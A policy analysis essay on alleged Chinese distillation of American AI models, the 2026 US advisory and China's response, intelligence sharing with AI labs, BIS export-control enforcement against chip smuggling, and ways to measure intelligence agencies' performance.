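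OpenAI reported the same month that adversarial distillation on its platform seemed to come mostly from China and occasionally from Russia. It said DeepSeek had hidden the source of its requests behind other companies' routing services. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, but noted that such attacks were not limited to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected these figures in its April report. The figures come from companies that compete with the accused firms and hold most of the evidence.

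The committee also investigated the relay services that resell access to American models in China, where the developers don't offer it. One relay company advertises distillation as a use for its service, and another handles more than $1 million of model usage a day. But many customers seem to be ordinary people. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, the top listings for Claude access showed 50,000 transactions. So a developer that traces suspicious traffic to a relay can't assume that a rival lab is behind all of it.

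The relays carry their traffic over China Telecom and China Unicom, and the committee concludes that firms answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt and answer. That goes a little too far, because a telephone company can't easily read well-encrypted messages. The relay operators are the greater concern, because they have to handle the text itself and Chinese law can require them to cooperate with intelligence work.

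### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation officially in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The document accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

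The advisory lists signs that developers can look for. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) highlights accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, pools of accounts that behave alike, and sudden changes in identifying data. A hospital's automated records system might also run continuously, so several of these signs together are much better evidence than any one of them.

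Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models were out by the end of January 2025, but the twelve include GPT-5, which came out that August. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, since the list also includes older models such as GPT-4o, but it suggests that somebody merged several sets of findings without checking the dates.

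The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The published numbers don't establish this. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would have been less than 1 percent of the total. But volume may be the wrong measure if the distilled answers were mainly used to refine a nearly finished model. At that stage, a small set of good reasoning examples can improve a model a great deal. To settle the question, an outsider would need to see the training data or compare versions of the model trained with and without the distilled data.

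The timing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 also suggests that distillation was used to refine the model late in its development. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had about five weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, which is hardly enough time to build a model, though it is enough to improve an existing one. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

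The advisory calls DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000, which adds less than 3 percent. The omission is large only if one counts what DeepSeek would have spent to create equally good data itself, which is also a reasonable calculation.

The agencies judge that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence standards define "likely" as a 55 to 80 percent chance. Awareness is much weaker than direction, and the advisory doesn't claim that any Chinese agency ordered the distillation or paid for it. This matters because a company acting alone may stop if distillation gets too expensive, while a state that wants the results can cover the cost.

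### The replies, and whether this is theft

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It also said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. A foreign ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

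The ministry is right about the technique, and the American advisory also calls distillation legitimate and useful. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The comparison with Chinese models is less convincing, because an American company doesn't need to deceive anyone to learn from weights that a Chinese lab has published under a licence permitting such use.

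Some people object more generally to calling distillation "theft". The developer still has its model and may have been paid for every answer. American labs also trained their own models on enormous amounts of text, much of it without the authors' permission, so some see little difference when another company trains on the output of those models.

The accusation is strongest where a company opened accounts under false names after the developer had refused to serve it. That is deception whatever the company did with the answers, but it is less clear whether it is also a crime. The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledges that existing law doesn't always clearly cover some of the conduct it calls stealing, and it wants Congress to define adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. It also recommends referring suitable cases to prosecutors under existing espionage and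 computer-fraud laws.

But its proposed definition is too broad. It would cover anyone who broke a developer's terms by using a model's answers to help improve a competing system. That could include an American startup that used a few thousand of Claude's answers to tune its own product. A definition based on false identities and evaded bans would cover the campaigns in the advisory without letting companies decide what counts as a crime through their terms of service.

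American officials also disagree about how much harm distillation can do. On the day the advisory warned of a threat to the country's technological leadership, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". A lab that only copied would always be behind. But the advisory says the companies take the best abilities of several American models, and a lab that added good research of its own might get ahead in some fields.

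### Answering suspected distillers

The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that the suggestions include shortening the model's reasoning, varying its style and switching suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A rival that trains on these answers learns less from each one, and keeping the change secret avoids prompting the rival to open new accounts.

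A wrongly suspected customer wouldn't be told either. A small engineering company might pay for the best model, receive answers from a worse one and never learn why its work had suffered. It would be fairer to ask suspects to prove their identity first and to alter answers only in confirmed cases. The method may also stop working because, according to the advisory, some operators already test the quality of the answers they receive.

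Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from other threats. She preferred measures that also help with other problems, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models. That seems sensible, because a security team that spends more time on suspicious accounts has less time to protect model weights.

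### What agencies know and what companies know

A company knows who opened which file, who entered the building and which card paid for an account. It doesn't know what a foreign service has told its officers to get, which recruiters they use or which middlemen make the payments. An intelligence service can learn this by intercepting messages or recruiting agents abroad, but it doesn't normally have the company's logs.

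Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees and one of them is passing secrets to a rival. If monitoring software wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff, the lab has about 40 innocent suspects. If an intelligence agency knows that the rival has recruited someone on a particular team of 20, the same software would probably flag no innocent person on that team. The agency also needs the lab's help to identify the person, because the evidence is in the lab's records.

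Distillation poses a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only their own accounts. The advisory says the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests among providers, so it recommends that developers, cloud companies and resellers compare what they have seen. An intelligence agency that knew which relay a foreign lab was paying could alert all of them to it.

A rival's instructions to its spies are especially valuable, as the Soviet list of Western technology to acquire was to Western governments. A list of the American training methods that a Chinese lab had requested would help American labs decide which files to protect first and show what the Chinese lab hadn't worked out for itself.

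Agencies hesitate to share such information because it may expose the source. If a lab dismisses an engineer the week after he meets a foreign recruiter, the recruiter's employers will wonder how the lab found out. A vaguer warning protects the source but gives the lab less to act on.

### Joining the two

Section 4(c) of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026) is the main attempt to combine the two kinds of knowledge. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. They are to do this through the NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023.

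The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, running joint exercises in which friendly hackers attack the company's systems, and helping to vet staff. Agencies may also help protect data centres and give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. The memorandum explicitly includes protection against distillation.

Section 4(c) doesn't mention the FBI. The NSA is the natural partner for detecting foreign hackers, but a lab that suspects one of its own engineers will need the FBI. Under the memorandum, agencies are to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", so a lab could get different advice from two agencies. The NSA and the FBI both signed the September advisory, which suggests that they can at least cooperate on distillation.

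The House Intelligence Committee discussed the wider problem at a hearing on 21 July 2026. The committee's *Crawford Announces Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) describes the hearing as part of a year-long review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, with former national security adviser H. R. McMaster among the witnesses. The commission had criticised agencies for not sharing information with one another. Much of the missing information about AI belongs to companies, and a president cannot simply order them to share it.

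DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the committee American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In testimony to the same committee that year, Feith proposed that the government give labs classified warnings, rapid help after an intrusion, and support with vetting and investigations. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for monitoring and for controlling access to their most sensitive systems.

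Closer cooperation can create new risks. In its paper on the national laboratories, CSIS warns that frontier AI work there shares space with other sensitive research, so a hacker looking for a company's AI secrets might also learn something about nuclear-related work. Moving model weights to a more secure building also doesn't help much if the company leaves old copies at the original site.

### Objections to vetting and monitoring

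AI labs employ many people who were born in China or have family there, and security vetting tends to treat foreign relatives as a risk. Employees can reasonably fear losing access to important work because of where their parents live. They often cite the precedent of the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the Justice Department began in 2018. The department ended it in 2022, after prosecutors had dropped several cases and critics had said it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

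The same argument came up at a House hearing on Chinese economic espionage on 25 June 2026. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some of those present cautioned against broad anti-China measures. *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) lists John C. Yang of the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice among the witnesses.

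A security argument also supports their position. Most leading researchers of Chinese origin have stayed at American institutions. If suspicion drove some of them to Chinese labs, they would take far more useful knowledge than Ding's files contained.

Government help with vetting could also be unfair to employees. A company may receive a warning about an employee based on secret intelligence that it can't show him. If it moves him to other work without telling him why, he can't correct a mistaken identity or explain an innocent meeting. NSPM-11 requires agencies' own use of AI to respect civil liberties and forbids using American AI for unlawful surveillance, but neither provision clearly covers a private employer that acts on an agency's tip.

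The company may also pass information about its staff to the agency. An employer can usually read messages on its own systems, so a voluntary partnership could let an agency obtain staff records without a court order, just as it could with customers' chats. A written limit on what the company may hand over, and a way for employees to challenge a decision, would partly address this objection.

Monitoring could also deter people from reporting dangerous practices at a lab, since someone gathering evidence for a regulator may open the same unusual files as a spy. Toner told the Senate that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments and the public understand the risks of AI. A lab could reduce the problem by giving staff a protected complaints channel that the security team can't read.

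Some of the best protections don't require investigating employees' private lives. A lab can require two people to approve any copy of the weights, let very few people request one, and limit how fast data leaves. These rules apply equally to all employees, wherever they come from, and would also stop an outside hacker who had stolen one employee's password. The lab could then reserve detailed vetting for the few people who can still reach the weights, preferably with their knowledge and a right of appeal.

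## Getting intelligence to those who can act

An intelligence officer who finds a chip smuggler can't refuse him a licence or charge him with a crime. In the United States, those powers belong mainly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and federal prosecutors, who need the officer's report in time to act and in a form they can use.

### One report's route

Suppose an agency intercepts a message suggesting that a distributor founded six months ago in Southeast Asia will pass 500 accelerators to a barred Chinese buyer. A linguist translates the message, an analyst connects the distributor with a known middleman, and the agency sends a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its Information Triage Unit, which reviews intelligence on foreign buyers, can compare the report with licence applications, and officials then decide what to do. The figures below come from BIS's *Annual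 Report to Congress* for 2025 and cover goods of every kind, including guns and aircraft parts.

| Action | Main drawback | Use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a licence | Works only if the seller has applied for one | About 30,500 applications processed; no count of refusals |
| Put the firm on the Entity List, so that sellers need a licence to supply it | The list is public, and the owners can register a new company | 142 additions |
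| Warn exporters | A seller may tip off the customer | No count |
| Hold or seize the shipment | The goods must still be within reach | 705 detentions, 232 seizures |
| Refer the case to prosecutors | Needs evidence fit for open court | 65 people and companies convicted |

A quiet warning to the seller of the 500 accelerators is probably the best first step, because it could stop the shipment within a day. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres gives such warnings legal force in some cases. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS can require a licence just by informing a company that certain items might end up in a data centre covered by the rule. Prosecutors may want BIS to wait, though, because a cancelled order could prompt the distributor to destroy its records.

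The US Bureau of Industry and Security took 62 days on average to process a licence application in 2025, so an intelligence report that takes three months will usually arrive after the decision. The bureau's own checks on foreign buyers seldom supply the missing information in time, since only 54 of the 1,840 it completed in fiscal 2025 took place before the goods had shipped.

### Where the report stalls

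The first obstacle is classification. The report reveals that the agency can read the distributor's messages, so very few people are allowed to see it. The agency can write a second version that includes only the distributor's links to a barred buyer. That may be enough for a licensing officer, but an officer trying to intercept the shipment needs a date, and the date might expose the source.

BIS also needs someone with a clearance to read the report in a secure room. Chung, the former intelligence officer who wants the agencies to work more closely with BIS, says it needs more secure offices and classified workstations. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials in other departments who review licence applications don't have ready access to all the relevant information, which BIS keeps in several classified and unclassified systems. These reviewers also told GAO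 that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms, but a condition based on a secret report could easily look redundant to an official who hasn't read it.

The lead then joins a queue. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, so an agent will probably leave a vague tip until last.

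Prosecutors can't simply show a jury an intercepted message, because the defence would ask how the government got it, and the agency might rather see the case dropped than answer. Investigators therefore try to prove the same facts from bank records, order forms and witnesses, which can take years when the records are abroad. BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, asked Congress in February 2026 to extend the time limit for export cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Secret intelligence is much easier to use for refusing a licence or listing a firm, because neither requires the proof that a criminal trial does.

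Even a clear and usable report can conflict with the Commerce Department's other job of promoting American exports. Chung says officials on the trade side regularly object to broad restrictions, and that their concerns reportedly contributed to the 2025 decision to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is odd for a bureau to announce this about its own rule, and the reason may be that the White House had lost patience with Commerce, or that Commerce wanted someone else to take the industry's complaints.

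Reports about famous people can avoid most of these obstacles, whereas a cabinet secretary is unlikely to write a memo about an unknown distributor. According to MeriTalk, CNN reported that intercepts indicating an affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, the Megaspeed executive, prompted Secretary of State Marco Rubio to circulate a classified memo to senior officials. Investigators have not concluded that she was a spy, and China denies it.

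### Ten people and a secure room

When Chung made his proposal in September 2025, BIS was getting intelligence mostly one item at a time, by email, phone call or briefing book. Intelligence staff joined the teams investigating particular companies, but only temporarily. Chung wanted about ten people to work at BIS every day, drawn from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Treasury's financial intelligence office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Agency heads could arrange this by written agreement, without a new law or budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could lend a secure room and computers until Congress paid for permanent ones.

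The team could be based in the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which, by Chung's account, now does little except stop agencies from interfering with one another's cases. The team's members would look for smuggling networks, vet buyers and draw on the technical experts at CAISI. They would also keep adding suspicious companies to the Unverified List, which names foreign firms whose legitimacy BIS can't confirm. Before BIS issued a new rule, they would look for ways a smuggler could evade it.

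Ten people assigned only to find more leads could make the backlog worse. If each found one a week, they would add about 500 a year, equal to the backlog that 26 BIS agents had in 2025. They would probably help more by telling agents which existing leads to drop.

Chung also wants the agencies to plan what they declassify. They could tell companies how smugglers tend to name their shell companies, or which places they ship through, without revealing the source. The model is the American decision to publish intelligence on Russia's military build-up before the invasion of Ukraine. But Russia couldn't easily hide an army once the intelligence was public, whereas a smuggler whose company name fits a published pattern can register a new one the same day. It would be better to publish facts that are hard for smugglers to change, such as the location of a warehouse, and to give the naming patterns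 privately to a few large sellers.

American services already share intelligence with their English-speaking partners. Chung proposes adding regular exchanges about AI with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Some governments will say things about smuggling in private that they wouldn't say in public because they fear a political or economic backlash. Both sides could benefit, since a Dutch official may know which Chinese factory has asked for an unusual repair, while BIS knows which distributor has been buying the parts. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and these governments have their own exporters to protect.

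Chung's main claim is that reporting on export controls will stay sporadic unless the agencies get clear direction, preferably by naming enforcement in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the classified ranking of topics. This is plausible, because collectors with too much to do start at the top of the list. But reports might also be rare because smugglers are hard to find, and then a higher rank would help less than Chung expects. Officials with access to the agencies' shared library could check this by counting the reports before and after a change in rank.

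### Two objections

Companies may tell BIS less if they think intelligence officers will read what they submit. Chung therefore proposes keeping companies' compliance reports from the people who direct intelligence collection, and having inspectors general or independent reviewers check that this is done.

That separation would make it harder for analysts to compare related evidence, such as a seller's report that a customer's address turned out to be an empty flat and intercepted messages about the same customer. One compromise would be to give the intelligence to the BIS official who holds the seller's report. That official could pass a foreign customer's name to the analysts only on suspicion of a violation, and withhold information about the seller's own business.

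Relations with companies seem to be getting worse even without intelligence officers present. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* mentions reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. A compliance manager who can't reach a licensing officer by phone is unlikely to volunteer a suspicion about a customer.

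The other objection is that analysts working inside a trade department may adjust their findings to suit trade policy. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) noted that export controls had become part of broader negotiations with China. An analyst with a damaging report on Chinese smuggling might feel pressure to soften it the week of a trade deal, or to make it harsher when talks are going badly.

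Chung argues that good intelligence would ease the conflict, because BIS could restrict the companies tied to China's military or security services and leave honest buyers alone. This works when trade officials are worried about honest buyers, but not when they want a suspicious sale to go ahead. The home agencies should therefore keep control of the analysts' pay and promotion, and send the same reports to the National Security Council.

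### What has been done since

Crowell & Moring describe the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as directing Commerce to work with the intelligence agencies to identify where chips get diverted, then expand its checks in the riskiest countries. Two months later, Chung complained that the plan gave no details on how to do this. Most of the visible progress since then has been in funding and enforcement staff.

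| | Earlier | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million (2024) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Export control officers abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, and Congress granted about 39 percent of the requested increase over 2024. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, most of the 2027 request, if it became law.

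In July 2026 the head of BIS still said his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". His testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), doesn't mention intelligence officers on loan or secure rooms. The closest item in the budget request is 57 new staff for leads and prosecutions, which *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* (Easterling, 2026) describes as part of an effort to detect violations earlier. BIS also wants 38 engineers, who could judge whether a chip in an intelligence report is controlled and later testify about it in court.

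It is not publicly known whether Chung's ten people ever arrived. Given the backlog, it makes sense to hire agents first, but they will need somewhere to read classified reports.

BIS has another office that works with intelligence from all sources. It deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, and now works mostly on rules to keep Chinese and Russian software out of cars. Kessler expects that work to become more routine, and then plans to consider similar rules for other sectors. Some of the office's analysts could instead help counter chip smuggling, since they already know how to combine secret reports with company records.

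A House bill, H.R. 4920, would have BIS improve its systems for exchanging data with intelligence agencies, companies and foreign partners, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation. This might fix part of the problem that GAO found, but staff would still need clearances, and BIS would still need people to match reports to applications.

### Jay Clayton's two jobs

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence since August, in charge of federal AI policy as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". He remains in that post. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report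 on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, which would be 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

The arrangement could save a lot of time. Normally the DNI's analysts assess a foreign AI project and send their report to the White House, where policy officials decide whether to act. Any further question goes back to the DNI and has to be ranked against other priorities. Clayton can now hear the policy question in one meeting and raise its rank himself, as the rules already allow when a new issue emerges. He can then take the answer straight to the President.

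He also knows the prosecutors' side, because he ran the federal prosecutor's office for the Southern District of New York before becoming DNI. In March 2026 that office brought the case alleging that three people conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of American servers to China. He should know better than most intelligence chiefs how much has to be cut from a secret report before a prosecutor can use it. But ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) points out that he has no background in the technology industry.

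The appointment helps less with the invented report about 500 accelerators, because Clayton can't refuse a licence and Trump's list of the group's leaders includes officials from the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission but nobody from Commerce. Much of the work is also domestic. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says Clayton will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, and *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) says the group is focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

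The main risk is that Clayton now supervises the analysts whose findings could show that his own policy is mistaken. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he told CNBC that pausing AI development was not a good strategy because other countries were still developing it. Whether foreign labs would keep going if American ones paused is an intelligence question. If his analysts concluded that Chinese labs were about to slow down for lack of chips, Clayton would have to take the President a finding that weakened his own argument. He might well do so, but an analyst with an uncertain finding would already know Clayton's public position.

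A Senate bill could create a similar conflict over exports. Section 709 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the DNI analyse the risks of AI exports before Commerce licensed them. The DNI would do this while leading a group charged with keeping America ahead in AI and serving an administration that wants to sell American AI abroad.

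When Clayton asks an AI company for a meeting, its lawyers can't easily tell whether Clayton is acting as head of AI policy or as head of American intelligence. The company might tell the head of AI policy about a security failure but not want the head of intelligence to have it on file.

There is no public evidence that Clayton has distorted an assessment, and Gold reports that he has received mostly positive marks in Washington so far. Still, it would be easy to guard against distortion by having a senior career analyst approve the AI assessments and send them to the National Security Council and the congressional intelligence committees on the same day that Clayton gets them. Clayton could still get a quick decision, and others could see what the analysts had written before he made his case.

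### Measuring the work

A congressional committee or an inspector general could judge this work by five measures without publishing secrets, but would need access to the classified files.

The first measure is the time from an event to the first useful warning. An overseer would choose an event after the facts are known, such as the day a foundry started making a new chip, and look for the earliest report that an official could have acted on. The median over many cases is safer than the average, which one badly missed event can distort. Recording the time from warning to action separately also helps, because most of the delay over Nvidia's A800 arose there.

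The overseer can also ask who noticed first. The public record gives these answers for some of the main AI cases.

| Case | First to notice, as far as is public | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A800 chip | Nvidia, which designed it | Understood the problem by December 2022; changed the limits in October 2023 |
| DeepSeek's progress | AI researchers and industry analysts | Officials seemed surprised in January 2025 |
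| TSMC-made dies in Huawei chips | Researchers who opened a chip in 2024 | Tightened the foundry rules in January 2025 |
| Suspected diversion through Megaspeed, which denies it | Commerce, by its own account, in 2024 | Asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 |
| China's prototype EUV machine | Reuters, in December 2025 | Not public |
| Distillation of American models | The AI companies | Issued an official warning in September 2026 |

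Outsiders come first in five of the six cases, but the table is biased towards them because agencies rarely announce what their spies notice. An overseer could add the date of the agencies' first report on each case. If outsiders still came first, the agencies should probably spend more time reading public sources and talking to companies. If an agency had known early and no one acted, the overseer should look at who received the report.

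Another measure is the share of reports that changed a decision. A month after each report, someone could ask the official who received it what he did differently as a result. If 180 of 200 reports changed nothing, the other 20 may still have justified the whole effort, and some of the 180 will have usefully confirmed a decision. But if reports on an intelligence question change no decisions for a year, it is probably the wrong question.

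Fines are easy to count, but they would be a bad substitute because only companies with money can pay them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025, a single settlement with the American design-software company Cadence supplied $95 million of BIS's $108 million in civil penalties. Stopping a shell company with no money would bring in no fines, even if it kept thousands of chips out of China.

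False alarms should be judged by the harm they cause as well as by their number. If 30 warnings out of 40 prove wrong, that is acceptable when each leads only to a phone call, but not when each puts an honest distributor on the Entity List. A very low number of false alarms is also a bad sign, because analysts may be reporting only what they are sure of. Some warnings will be hard to classify as right or wrong, since a smuggler who has prepared for an inspection looks the same as an honest company.

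The last measure is how many requirements the agencies have retired because someone answered the question or already made the decision it was meant to inform. If the list of requirements only grows, collectors are probably still working on questions that no longer matter. Managers could inflate this number by closing a requirement and reissuing it under another name, so the overseer should ask what the collectors who worked on the closed requirement are doing now.
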